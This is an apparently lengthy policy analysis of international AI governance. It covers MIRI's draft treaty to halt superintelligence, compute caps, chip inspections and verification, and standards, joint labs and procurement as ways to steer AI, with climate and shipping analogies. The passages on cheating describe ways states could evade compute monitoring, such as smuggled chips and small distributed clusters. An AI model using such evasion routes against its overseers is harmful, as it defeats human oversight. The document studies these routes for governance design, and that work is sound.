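Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) set out fifteen articles with commentary in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They fear that a superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone. Nobody yet knows how to make such a system reliably pursue the goals people intend, which is known as the alignment problem. They consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable and would halt progress towards superintelligence until this problem is solved, possibly for decades.

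The United States and China would lead the coalition. At first they would be the only members of its Executive Council, which would decide by consensus, and Scher and colleagues expect their influence to bring in nearly all other states. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear facilities. A technical body would run the system. In an emergency, its director could change the thresholds immediately, but the change would expire after 30 days unless the council agreed to it.

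| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve, and developers may use only listed techniques |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on a model older than the treaty | Banned |

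The cap is low compared with recent training runs. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and the largest runs have probably passed 10^26, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. People could keep using existing models, including the 50 to 100 that were already over the cap by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues would rather limit a model's abilities than its training compute, but nobody can reliably predict those abilities before training.

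Members would have to keep every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, at a declared site open to inspection. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so the owner of an undeclared cluster that size could train small models but would struggle to complete a banned run. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and members would give 14 days' notice before moving any. Members would have 120 days to find and register their clusters, which looks unrealistic because an appendix to the draft allows two years to track down those with 16 to 100 chips.

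Under a cap on compute, researchers could still find ways to get more out of the same amount, so the draft also restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training across scattered computers, and on faster AI chips. Research on specific uses, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted. Inspectors would interview researchers, track their job changes and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading companies have only about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical, though millions more people know the basics.

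States outside the coalition could not buy AI chips or chipmaking machines from members, though they could still rent monitored computing power. If any state tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions, then launch cyberattacks and, as a last resort, military strikes on its data centres. A member could withdraw with a year's notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment, and it would still face the same threats. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that there is no political will for such a treaty. They sketch a gradual approach that starts with hotlines, shared information and advance notice of large training runs.

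### A treaty that pauses only dangerous models

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty under which governments would pause development only when a particular model appeared too dangerous. National AI safety institutes, such as UK AISI, would set a compute threshold. Developers of models above that threshold would have to submit to tests of the model and audits of their security and management. Some tests would take place during training, with access to the model's inner workings. If the institutes judged the risk unacceptable, governments would have to make the developer stop.

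Scholefield and colleagues leave the choice of compute threshold to the institutes. Most of the proposals they review would regulate models above such a threshold, and those that give a number start regulating at anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. This ten-thousandfold range suggests that nobody has a firm basis for choosing a number.

The conditional treaty is better suited to choosing between development paths. Two models trained with the same amount of compute count equally towards the MIRI cap, even if one is much safer. Under the conditional treaty, the institutes could stop the dangerous one and let the other continue. But they would need good evidence to tell them apart, and UK AISI itself has said that current tests cannot certify a system as safe.

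A test during training may also come too late, when a dangerous model already exists. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that the model's owner could not prove to a rival government that every copy had been deleted, because weights are easy to copy and ordinary training leaves copies on many chips. Governments would then have to watch every computer able to run the model. Running it might take only a few chips, even if training it took 10,000 or more. Barnett therefore favours stopping before training begins. He co-wrote the MIRI draft, so his paper is not independent support for it.

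### What inspectors can find out

Inspectors could start counting chips almost immediately. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how they could visit data centres, record the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Big sites are hard to hide because they use a lot of power, and satellites can see the power lines and waste heat. An H100 chip uses about 700 watts, so 10,000 of them draw 7 megawatts before cooling. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites of that size, but are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and expect difficulty below 100.

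Finding out how much training the chips do is harder. Under the draft's assumptions, 10,000 H100s would reach the cap of 10^24 FLOP in about 1.2 days. The operator would have to account for 96% of the chips' time in a 30-day month to show that there was no time for a banned run. The largest known data centre has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), and could reach the cap in about 11 minutes. Its operator would have to account for 99.97% of the month, and records probably can't be that precise.

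Inspectors could instead make large training runs impractical. Training requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. The chips could still run finished models for users but could not efficiently train a large model together. If training were capped at as little as 10^24 FLOP, the groups would have to be smaller or closely watched, since 128 H100s could reach that cap in about three months.

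Inspectors would find it even harder to tell which training method the chips are running. Suppose two data centres have 10,000 chips each, and one is training an ordinary language model while the other trains the Predictor from Bengio's Scientist AI. Both systems are neural networks, so both sets of chips would be multiplying matrices, and their power use and data traffic could look much the same. The important differences are in how the developers labelled the training data and what the training rewards. Inspectors would have to examine the code and data, then check that the chips had used them.

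One check is to repeat parts of the declared work on a computer that both sides trust. If 5% of the declared steps were false, a random sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one false step. But sampling cannot detect undeclared chips, and a cheater might design code and data to pass the check.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper mostly by RAND researchers, describes six largely independent layers of verification. Three use technology in or around the chips, and three depend on people. The ratings below draw on this work and MIRI's.

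| Method | Number and location of chips | Amount of training | Kind of AI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registries and sales records | Good, especially for new chips | Upper limit only | None | Smuggled and resold chips |
| Satellite images and power data | Good above 10,000 chips, doubtful around 1,000 | Very little | None | Small sites are easy to miss |
| Inspectors and cameras on site | Very good at declared sites | Good only if chips are switched off | Only with access to code and data | Inspectors must know where to go |
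| Power sensors and network taps | Little | Potentially good | Partial | Operators can probably evade present versions |
| Re-running declared work | None | Good for declared work | Good for declared work | Needs sensitive data and a trusted computer |
| Security features in chips | Potentially good | Potentially very good | Potentially very good | Existing chips are not secure enough |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Possible | Possible | Possible | Depends on who knows and whether they talk |
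| Intelligence agencies | Good for large sites | Uncertain | Uncertain | Hard to share evidence without exposing sources |

Whistleblower and interview programmes need little preparation. The technical layers of verification need much more, and Baker and colleagues expect that states will be able to get around them until research makes substantial progress. Scher and colleagues cite estimates that secure monitoring features in chips are two to five years away, though less secure versions could come sooner.

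Barnett argues that governments need largely the same infrastructure to steer AI as to halt it. This is true of chip registries and access to sites, but a halt can work with less information. If inspectors don't trust their instruments, the owner can switch the chips off and let the inspectors check that they stay off. A rule about which methods developers may use has no such fallback, because the chips have to keep running the approved method. The MIRI draft includes a check on methods for training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, but developers would have to show inspectors all their training code and data. States can verify the direction of development if they accept that much access, but counting chips requires much less.

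### How better algorithms erode a cap

If the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, a cap must fall to a ninth of its original level within two years to have the same effect. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would have to drop to about 1.1 × 10^23. The limit on unmonitored clusters would also have to fall, from 16 H100s to fewer than two.

The true rate may be higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that it is between twofold and fiftyfold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that found a rate between twofold and sixfold. At the high end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the requirement halves every two months.

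| Yearly fall in compute needed | Cap after two years with the same effect as 10^24 FLOP now | Time until one H100 could match a 10^24 FLOP run of today in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 2.5 × 10^23 | 5 years |
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10^23 | 3.2 years |
| 10-fold | 10^22 | 1.5 years |
| 60-fold | 2.8 × 10^20 | 10 months |

The MIRI draft is now about a year old. At the tenfold rate, a developer can do with 10^24 FLOP today what then took 10^25, about three times the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. To get the effect the draft aimed for, states would now need a cap nearer 10^23 FLOP.

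A halt might slow this erosion. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 may come from the switch from an older design to the transformer and from a better balance between model size and training data. Both changes help more as models grow. In one comparison described by Epoch AI, the transformer was 6 times as efficient as the older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If much of the progress came from using more compute, a cap on compute should reduce it. However, the experiments were tiny, and the estimate for large models extrapolates across five orders of magnitude.

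Epoch AI thinks better training data also explains much of the progress, and a cap would do less to stop data from improving. In one early example of distillation, where a student model learns from a teacher model's outputs, the student kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the training compute. Under a halt, small developers could still distill existing models and might quickly approach today's frontier, though distillation alone would not take them past it.

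Scher and colleagues rely on the research restrictions to stop the remaining progress, but those restrictions mostly target people. In 2025 they judged that existing models did not obviously do enough AI research to make running them dangerous. AI now does a substantial share of Anthropic's research with only high-level supervision. If models that can do this stay in use, inspectors must also find out what people use them for, which Scher and colleagues consider much harder than detecting training.

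### Cheating, the American lead and secrets

A state might sign the treaty and continue prohibited training in secret. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even 100,000 in one place could pass the treaty's cap of 10^24 FLOP in under three hours. Smaller sites would be harder to find, and 100 clusters of 16 chips could reach the cap in about a week if training across separate sites lost no efficiency. In practice it would lose some, but Barnett notes that leading companies keep publishing ways to reduce the loss.

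Secret projects also need people, any of whom might report them, so large projects are much more likely to come to light than small ones. If 500 people knew about a project and each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report would be over 99%. With only 20 people, it would be 18%. The draft offers whistleblowers asylum and protection for their families, but in a country that punishes disclosure severely, each person's chance of reporting could be far below 1%.

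Members could also request surprise inspections, up to 20 a year in any one country. Since the Executive Council would have to approve each one by consensus, the United States and China could each block inspections of their own sites. Baker and colleagues observe that in nuclear control, other states can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation. That might give a rival enough warning to respond, even without proof. Inspections between enemies have encouraging precedents, such as the hundreds carried out in the first few years of the 1991 START treaty on nuclear weapons. But the nuclear non-proliferation treaty has not stopped India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea from acquiring the bomb, and Scher and colleagues think that even one such failure with superintelligence could be fatal.

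*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that states deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. Deterrence requires less agreement than a treaty, but it rewards whoever hides a project best, and a state might attack because it misread what its rival was doing.

American critics can object that a halt would give away their country's lead, and Scher and colleagues concede that it would. The United States would lose more than its lead of a few months in AI models. Members could normally sell AI chips to one another, so China would regain access to the chips that American export controls now block. The United States would keep a veto over sales of chipmaking equipment, which matters more than chips in the long run, and both countries could keep using their existing models. Whether that is a good bargain depends largely on how dangerous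 the race is, as in the worked game.

Scher and Thiergart also mention that the United States could regulate its own companies without an international treaty, at least for a while, if export controls and strong protection against the theft of model weights kept the American lead secure. That looked more plausible in 2024 than it does now that Chinese open-weight models are close behind.

Inspections also expose secrets. Under the draft, developers would have to give the technical body supervised access to their code and data, and an inspector could remember a useful idea without copying any files. Military data centres are even more sensitive. The draft would let them rely more on automatic instruments and less on foreign visitors, but Baker and colleagues say these instruments still need development. States that wanted a treaty soon would therefore have to either reveal more or switch off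 more chips.

Governments could misuse these powers at home, too. Scher and colleagues accept that tracking researchers and centralising chips could help an authoritarian state, but argue that whoever first controlled a superintelligence would have far more power. This argument will persuade only people who think superintelligence is likely to arrive soon without the treaty.

### How a halt would end

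Scher and colleagues do not settle the conditions for lifting the halt. They suggest that alignment researchers should first have a record of solving problems over several years, and that experts should agree the methods work. Governments would also need controls against misuse, and development would resume in a cautious project under global monitoring. Leaders might add conditions about unemployment or concentrated power. A halt with so many possible conditions could easily outlast the danger, especially since the United States and China would both have to agree to lift it.

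The treaty's supporters reply that a short deadline would be worse, because nobody knows how difficult alignment is, and a five-year pause might not be enough. The treaty would still have a review conference every three years, and leaders could end it early if the evidence was good. But experts already disagree about what such evidence would look like, and this could become a diplomatic dispute. A government that benefited from the halt would have a reason to keep asking for more proof.

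If a halt ended in disorder, the result could be more dangerous than the race it interrupted. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter now grows 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. If that continued through a three-year halt, the chips sold each quarter would have nearly 16 times as much computing power by the end, and a state that broke away could immediately train much larger models. The draft reduces this danger by restricting research on faster chips and allowing the council to limit production. The conditional treaty avoids much of the problem because it pauses models one at a time while everyone else keeps working.

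### When a cap creates its own lock-in

A cap on compute makes methods that use little compute more valuable. Some of these methods may be safer, but they would also appeal to a state that wanted to evade the treaty. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a new kind of AI outside today's neural networks might need far less hardware, and that their agreement would not hold if it succeeded. A small team could work on it with ordinary computers without alerting the inspectors who count chips. Successfully restricting large neural networks could therefore push research towards methods that are harder to monitor.

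The draft allows the council to restrict other kinds of AI if they seem likely to lead to superintelligence. This closes a loophole, but it could also block the alternatives that a pause was meant to help. Developers could use only techniques on the approved list for any run above 10^22 FLOP. A new, safer method would need the technical body's approval before anyone could test it at a useful scale, and American or Chinese inspectors could still refuse a particular run. Narrow tools would do best, because the draft encourages them and provides for exceptions.

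Today's leading developers could also benefit. Their largest models were trained with perhaps 100 times as much compute as the cap would allow a newcomer, and customers could keep using them during the halt. Businesses would keep adapting their software and staff to those models. Barnett expects society's growing dependence on AI to make restraint harder, and the same dependence would make it harder to replace the models already in use. In Arthur's terms, a halt on training but not use would let the leading technology keep gaining adopters while its rivals could not catch up.

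States could reduce this risk by reserving some monitored compute for methods not yet on the list. They could also allow larger runs for methods that did well in small-scale safety tests. Both changes would require inspectors to check which method a developer was really using, so states would have to grant more access to code and data than a simple cap on chips requires.

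## Joint research, technical standards and public purchasing as ways to change direction

States can make an alternative path for AI more attractive instead of capping compute or closing off the dominant path. They can pay for research that companies neglect, agree on technical standards, or buy the safer product for their own hospitals and offices. These tools need fewer inspectors than a halt, and a government can start using most of them alone. But they change AI's direction only if enough others follow, and they can promote a bad choice as effectively as a good one.

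### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

Bostrom proposed differential technological development as a way to survive the most dangerous inventions. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues adapted the idea for research funders, regulators and companies in *Differential technology development* (2022). The researchers look across a portfolio of technologies for those that would reduce a particular risk if they arrived earlier relative to the others. Funders can speed these up, and regulators can delay the technologies that add to the risk. The journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), presents the same idea under a new name.

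*Differential Technology Development* sorts the technologies worth speeding up by how they reduce risk. The examples below apply this scheme to proposals for safer AI.

| Type | How it reduces the risk | Sandberg's example | Possible example in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Modifies the risky technology | Carbon capture at a power station | Training that keeps a model's reasoning readable |
| Defensive | Protects people without modifying it | Universal vaccines against germs that laboratories alter | Repairing software flaws before AI agents can exploit them |
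| Substitute | Does the same job with less risk | Clean energy instead of fossil fuels | Scientist AI or narrow tools instead of a general agent |

Someone has to judge in advance which technologies are dangerous, and Sandbrink and colleagues conclude only that this is sometimes possible. In the 1960s, Soviet censors let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish research on surfaces that do not reflect radar because they saw no military use for it. American engineers translated his work and used it to develop a stealth bomber. Sandberg expects such judgments to be least reliable for general-purpose technologies, which include AI. The judgment is easier when the risk comes from a technology's defining feature. For example, a model that reasons in numbers nobody can read is inherently harder to monitor. It is much less clear whether Scientist AI would be safer in practice than an ordinary agent with a good guardrail.

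Sandberg also argues that research is most likely to solve a problem when it improves an existing standard technical core. By that argument, research is more likely to succeed at adding guardrails and readable reasoning to today's models than at producing designs to replace them. It is therefore probably least effective for the drastic changes that lock-in obstructs most.

Rivals may not see the policy as harmless either. In 2002 Bostrom classed technologies as neutral if they help attackers and defenders equally, but he welcomed their development by responsible countries because it would increase those countries' superiority over potential enemies. A rival would struggle to tell such a policy from a race. Sandberg accepts that the approach fails when people believe one side's gain is the other's loss.

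### When a few states can move the rest

Suppose ten states all follow the same AI development path. Each gains 3 units of benefit for every other state on its path, because they share tools, engineers and suppliers, so each now gets 27. A better path would give each state on it an extra 9 units. A state that switched alone would get only those 9, so none switches, although each would get 36 if they all moved together.

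The table shows the choice facing a state that is still on the old path. In the last column, the states on the better path restrict trade with outsiders, which lowers each outsider's payoff by 2 per member.

| States already on the better path | Payoff from joining them | Payoff from staying | Payoff from staying under the trade restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 27 | 27 |
| 1 | 12 | 24 | 22 |
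| 2 | 15 | 21 | 17 |
| 3 | 18 | 18 | 12 |
| 4 | 21 | 15 | 7 |

Once four states have committed, each of the others gains by following, and all ten end at 36. The trade restriction lowers this tipping point to three. The four pioneers get only 18 each until the others join, so they need to be confident that this will happen soon. If switching also reduced each state's payoff by 6, five pioneers would be needed, and the final gain would fall from 9 to 3. Research that makes this reduction smaller therefore makes tipping easier and increases the final gain.

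Heal and Kunreuther (2011), in *Tipping Climate Negotiations*, call a group that can get everyone else to follow it a tipping set. In their model, such a group exists if joining gets cheaper as others join and staying out eventually costs more than joining. Their example is the switch to unleaded petrol. The United States moved first and paid to find a substitute for lead and to adapt car engines. Japanese and European carmakers had to build the new engines anyway to keep selling to Americans, so the main cost left for other countries was changing their refineries. Italian petrol stations stocked unleaded fuel years before Italy formally adopted it, because German tourists needed it.

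States differ, however, and the most willing ones may have little influence. In another of Heal and Kunreuther's examples, each of ten players gains 1 for every other player that joins a treaty, but gives up a different amount by joining, from 0.91 for the first to 9.1 for the tenth. If the tenth joins, the first follows, then the second, and so on up to the ninth. If the fifth joins instead, only the first four follow. The tenth player can therefore bring in everyone else, but it then gains 9 and gives up 9.1, so the others would have to pay it to stay. The European Union had limited its own greenhouse gas emissions and urged others to do the same. Heal and Kunreuther infer from the result that the EU was not a tipping set by itself, though it might be part of one.

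### How the Montreal Protocol made it cheap to give up CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators, air conditioners and aerosol sprays, damaged the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. In 1985 scientists discovered a startling loss of ozone over Antarctica. Two years later, 23 countries signed the Montreal Protocol and agreed to halve their consumption of CFCs and similar chemicals by the end of the century. By August 2010, 196 countries had joined. The treaty threatened industries worth more than $350 billion in today's money in the United States alone, according to *Learning from the Montreal Protocol*.

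The largest producer of CFCs, the American company Du Pont, had developed a substitute and could profit from a phase-out. Heal and Kunreuther say this explains much of the American support for a phase-out. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, Sunstein (2011) explains American policy by perceived costs and benefits, which favoured the ozone treaty and counted against the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases. Daniel Magraw replies that Sunstein's comparison plays down how different the two problems are. According to *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action*, the benefits of giving up CFCs seemed to exceed the costs for most countries, and influential states even had reason to act alone.

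The treaty also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, which stopped manufacturers from moving abroad and selling back to members. *Earth stewardship* credits the threat of these restrictions with helping to turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem. In the worked race game, at a 30% risk of disaster, a state gets 64.9 by taking the fast path against a careful rival and 57 by being careful too. A trade penalty worth 8 on the fast path would make care the better choice for each state, provided it expected the other to be careful. Poorer countries had less to spend on replacing CFCs, so richer ones agreed to cover their costs.

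The Montreal Protocol's effect is less certain than its reputation suggests. *Learning from the Montreal Protocol* acknowledges some doubt about how much the treaty sped up the fall in emissions, and some manufacturers might have switched anyway once they had profitable substitutes.

AI does not yet have an equivalent of Du Pont's substitute, such as a safer general assistant that does the same work at a similar price. A leading developer with one to sell might support a rule that rivals would find harder to meet. Cheating is also less dangerous with CFCs. Bostrom gives ozone-destroying chemicals as an example of a technology for which imperfect enforcement may be enough, since a small illegal factory does little damage to the atmosphere. If one uncontrolled AI system could cause a catastrophe, states would still need some of the limits and inspections described earlier, even if the safer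 path were popular.

### Oil tankers and the value of visible rules

Until the 1950s, tankers that had delivered their oil filled some of their empty tanks with seawater for ballast, washed out the others, and pumped the oily water into the sea. About 0.4% of the cargo stayed in the tanks after delivery, or 400 tons on an average voyage, and the world's tankers discharged a million tons or more each year. Mitchell (1995), in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*, compares two ways states tried to stop this under MARPOL, the convention on pollution from ships.

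One set of rules limited the discharges. A ship could release no visible oil within 50 miles of a coast, no more than 60 litres per mile elsewhere, and no more than 1/15,000 of its cargo capacity over a whole voyage. For a tanker carrying 100,000 tons, the last limit meant less than 7 tons instead of 400. If everyone had obeyed, the rules would have almost eliminated this kind of pollution.

Other rules required large tankers to have separate ballast tanks, a system that washed the cargo tanks with crude oil instead of seawater, or both, depending on the ship's age. Separate tanks added $5 million to the cost of a ship and $1,500 to each voyage, with no economic benefit to the owner. Careful operation without them could save $17,000 worth of oil per voyage. The industry therefore preferred the discharge limits. Most shipping states accepted the equipment rules largely to avert an American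 proposal for double hulls, which would have cost even more.

Mitchell (1994), in *Regime design matters*, found that owners complied far more with the equipment rules, which they disliked, than with the discharge limits, although they had strong financial reasons to break both. To enforce the discharge limits, aircraft and naval patrols had to catch a ship discharging oil, and outside the coastal zone only the country where it was registered could prosecute. An inspector in any port could see whether a ship had separate ballast tanks, and could detain it if it did not. Governments already inspected ships, so enforcing the equipment rules cost them little. The equipment also prevented discharge violations, since a ship that doesn't put ballast water in its cargo tanks has less oily water to get rid of.

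This switch was expensive for shipowners, though governments could enforce it cheaply. States reduced the owners' costs by phasing in the rules. Owners of older tankers could choose between the two kinds of equipment, and only tankers built after 1982 needed both. Ships still discharged oil illegally. A later OECD report cites a study which estimated that routine illegal discharges from ships each year amounted to over eight times the *Exxon Valdez* spill.

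For AI, a rule that a model must never deceive its users is like a discharge limit, because an inspector would have to catch the model deceiving someone. A rule that the model's design must produce readable text after a certain number of steps is more like a requirement to fit ballast tanks, because an inspector can check the design. But a company can show inspectors one model and serve customers another, whereas a ship cannot easily swap its tanks after leaving port. Required equipment can also be installed without serving its purpose. In the 1960s the United States began to fit nuclear weapons with locks that needed a code, but Sandberg reports that resentful officers delayed the system for years and may have set the codes to all zeros.

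### A joint laboratory for AI

The economist Scott Barrett suggested a sequence for climate technology that could also suit AI. In *Barrett Proposal*, a summary from the Harvard Project on Climate Agreements, countries first fund a joint research programme, then agree on standards that require industries to use the resulting technology. If enough large economies adopt a standard, it becomes the world's default, even in countries that never promised to cut emissions. The summary warns that governments may have little incentive to contribute enough, because others would share the benefits.

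Joint research could change the incentives in an AI race if it made the careful path quicker. In the worked game, a state on the fast path has a 90% chance of beating a careful rival. If research reduced that chance to 70%, the fast path would yield a payoff of 54.7 against a careful rival, less than the 57 a state would get by also being careful, and the prisoner's dilemma would become a trust dilemma. At 60%, a state would do best to be careful whatever its rival did. The laboratory would therefore only have to narrow the gap between the two paths, even if its method remained slower than the present one.

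Most proposals for such a laboratory are modelled on CERN, the particle physics centre near Geneva where European states share the cost of machines that none would build alone. *Building CERN for AI*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes an institution whose first members would be countries in the EU and the European Economic Area, with trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Member countries would keep control, with guidance from two independent expert boards. Membership would have tiers, so that more countries could join later without gaining access to sensitive technology. The institution would pursue several research bets at once to make AI trustworthy, with a proposed budget of €35 billion over three years.

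Official programmes have been much smaller. The president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, said in Paris in February 2025 that Europe wanted to replicate CERN's success, and announced €200 billion of investment in AI. Switzerland hosts CERN but might have only a limited part in the new institution because it is outside the EU, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe's 'CERN for AI'*. In October 2025 the Commission announced plans for the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE), a virtual institute that officials also describe as a CERN for AI, according to EURAXESS's *€100 Million AI in Science Pilot Projects Under Horizon Europe 2026–27* (2025). ERA Portal Austria's *EuroHPC JU launches call for proposals to strengthen European AI ecosystem* (2026) describes a separate call for proposals to connect the AI Factories, centres that give companies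 and researchers access to supercomputers.

| Programme | Budget | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| CFG's proposed CERN for AI | €35 billion over three years | Several approaches to trustworthy AI, with competitive computing power |
| RAISE pilot projects, 2026–27 | €100 million | AI tools for scientific research |
| Coordination of AI Factories, April 2026 | €25 million | Shared support for companies and researchers |

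At its third-quarter 2026 rate, Anthropic would spend about as much on compute and infrastructure in one year as CFG's budget provides for three. The RAISE pilot money would cover roughly a day of that spending. A European laboratory with CFG's budget would therefore have trouble building the world's most capable model, but it could afford to test neglected methods, since that budget is more than a thousand times what LawZero began with. It could spend €1 billion on each of ten methods and still have most of its money left for scaling up the best. It could also train a Scientist AI and an ordinary model with the same amount of compute, a comparison nobody has made.

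RAISE is unlikely to do this, because its purpose is to help scientists use AI. Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* argues that the Commission's initiatives fall far short of what Europe needs. In CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026), the AI researchers Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens call for a single centre with CERN's independence and long-term funding. They justify it partly by Europe's technological sovereignty, but a centre with that aim might sensibly copy whatever the American leaders were doing rather than look for a safer method.

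### Standards tied to market access

States that adopt a safer method can require it of anyone who sells to them. Such a rule can also influence foreign manufacturers who want those customers, as the unleaded petrol case shows. In *Beyond the Space Race*, Scott says the EU hopes its AI rules will be as influential as its data-protection law, but warns that strict requirements may not keep up with the technology.

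Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, says an effective agreement must persuade countries to join, make them comply, and require them to change a great deal. Nearly every country joined the 1992 climate convention and every member complied, but it did not require anyone to reduce emissions. The Kyoto Protocol did require some reductions, but by 2005 Canada was about 30 percentage points over its target with no serious prospect of meeting it. Everyone could likewise sign an AI standard if it only described what the leading companies already do.

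Trade restrictions can encourage states to join an agreement and comply with it, but Barrett doubts that states will always carry out severe ones. In the ten-state example, suppose the restriction also lowers each member's payoff by 1 for every outsider, because its own companies lose suppliers. The tipping point then goes back up from three to four, so the restriction no longer helps. A country that refused to let in the best AI models might face this problem, since its businesses would have to use weaker ones while foreign competitors did not.

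The border rule would have to apply to an AI model and its supplier rather than to what the model produces. Barrett explains that a tax based on the carbon emitted in making a product would be difficult to calculate, because two identical products from the same country can have very different footprints. Similarly, two AI models with quite different designs can write the same contract, so a rule that applied to the contract would be unworkable. To apply a standard to the model, officials would need to see the design of closed models, as they would for a rule on hidden reasoning.

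Member states could also reserve some benefits for one another. *Earth stewardship* describes a proposal by the economist William Nordhaus that countries in a climate agreement give one another trade benefits that outsiders would not receive. For AI, the benefits might be shared computing power, safety tools or a single approval valid in every member state. Such benefits would burden members less than a ban on popular products, and outsiders would find it harder to portray them as an attack.

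### Governments as customers and funders

A government can also support a safer method by being its first large customer. Dolfsma and Leydesdorff cite governments that bought Linux, the free operating system, to counter the dominance of Microsoft Windows, and mention that a state might require its agencies to use it. They also suggest making Microsoft publish its source code so that other companies could design products that work with Windows. For AI, a health service could buy only assistants whose reasoning stays readable, and insist on common interfaces so that it could change suppliers later.

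Solar power is the most encouraging precedent. Sandberg cites a rule of thumb that the price of a solar panel falls by 20% each time the total number shipped doubles. Germany and Spain paid generous prices for solar electricity, and large new factories in China then cut the cost of panels further. When Heal and Kunreuther wrote, China exported almost 95% of its panels, many of them to Germany, which had over 40% of the world's installed solar capacity. Although the Europeans mainly wanted cleaner power and the Chinese wanted an export industry, together they made an alternative to fossil fuels much cheaper without first agreeing on a global treaty.

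Early purchases matter most because a new technology needs fewer of them to double its total use. Suppose that two AI methods both became 20% cheaper with each doubling of their total use, and that customers had used the established one a million times and the new one a thousand times. Another million uses of each would reduce the established method's price by 20% and the new one's by about 89%. Nobody knows whether safer AI methods would get cheaper this way. The price of ordinary AI is also falling about 13-fold a year, far faster than the price of solar panels ever fell, so a government would have to buy quickly to help a new method catch up.

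Someone has to pay for the research before governments can buy a method, and a lack of coordination among funders can help here. Sandberg observes that a safety project needs only one funder to believe in it. If ten independent funders each had a 30% chance of recognising a good project, it would get money 97% of the time, compared with 30% if a single committee with the same chance decided. But independence is dangerous when a project is harmful. If each funder had a 5% chance of supporting such a project by mistake, at least one would do so 40% of the time. States should therefore agree on which research to avoid, but each can decide for itself which safe methods to support.

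New funding also meets less resistance than a ban. Academic researchers follow funding readily (perhaps too readily, Sandberg thinks), so a few countries with steady budgets could build up a research community around a neglected method. Those countries would have to fund it long enough for doctoral students to expect jobs in it.

### What states outside the United States and China could do

Middle-sized countries do not have the leading AI companies, but they have customers, researchers and public budgets. They could pool researchers and public money in a laboratory such as the one CFG proposes, or start smaller, with a common fund for testing alternative designs, for example. According to Scott, the African Union's 2023 framework on AI and data is an effort to pool resources and set regional standards, and a working group of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) has been trying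 since early 2025 to build shared datasets. Such groups could also write one purchasing standard for all their members, so that a supplier would gain access to a large market by meeting it.

These countries can sometimes change the behaviour of a superpower. In 2002 the United States imposed tariffs on imported steel, and the World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled against them. The EU prepared tariffs of its own on politically sensitive goods such as citrus fruit from Florida, a state that could decide the next presidential election. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the EU's were due to begin. Barrett notes that the United States never considered leaving the WTO during the dispute, because membership was too valuable. By contrast, the United States left the Paris Agreement on climate change on 27 January 2026, as *How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World* records.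 An AI standard would probably need to offer benefits closer to the WTO's to keep a superpower from leaving.

A coalition that includes neither superpower might still fail to reach the tipping point, leaving its members to bear the pioneers' losses indefinitely, like the EU in Heal and Kunreuther's account of climate policy. Members can limit that danger by choosing changes that benefit them even if nobody follows, such as guardrails that prevent expensive mistakes in their own hospitals, or by making their commitments conditional on others joining. Conditional offers have a poor record, though. In Barrett's account, Europe offered in 1992 to adopt a carbon and energy tax, and at Kyoto to cut emissions by 15%, if other rich countries would do the same, but they refused both times.

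### How these tools could entrench a bad choice

A joint laboratory can narrow the range of research. Euratom's programme with the United States favoured the reactor that the Americans had already tested, and a committee that shares out AI money might likewise prefer large neural networks because they have the best results so far. CFG's plan for several research bets would partly address this, but the laboratory would face the same pressure when it decided which bet to scale up. States could reserve part of the budget for methods that have not yet been tested on a large scale, and keep national funders independent of the laboratory so that researchers it rejected could apply elsewhere.

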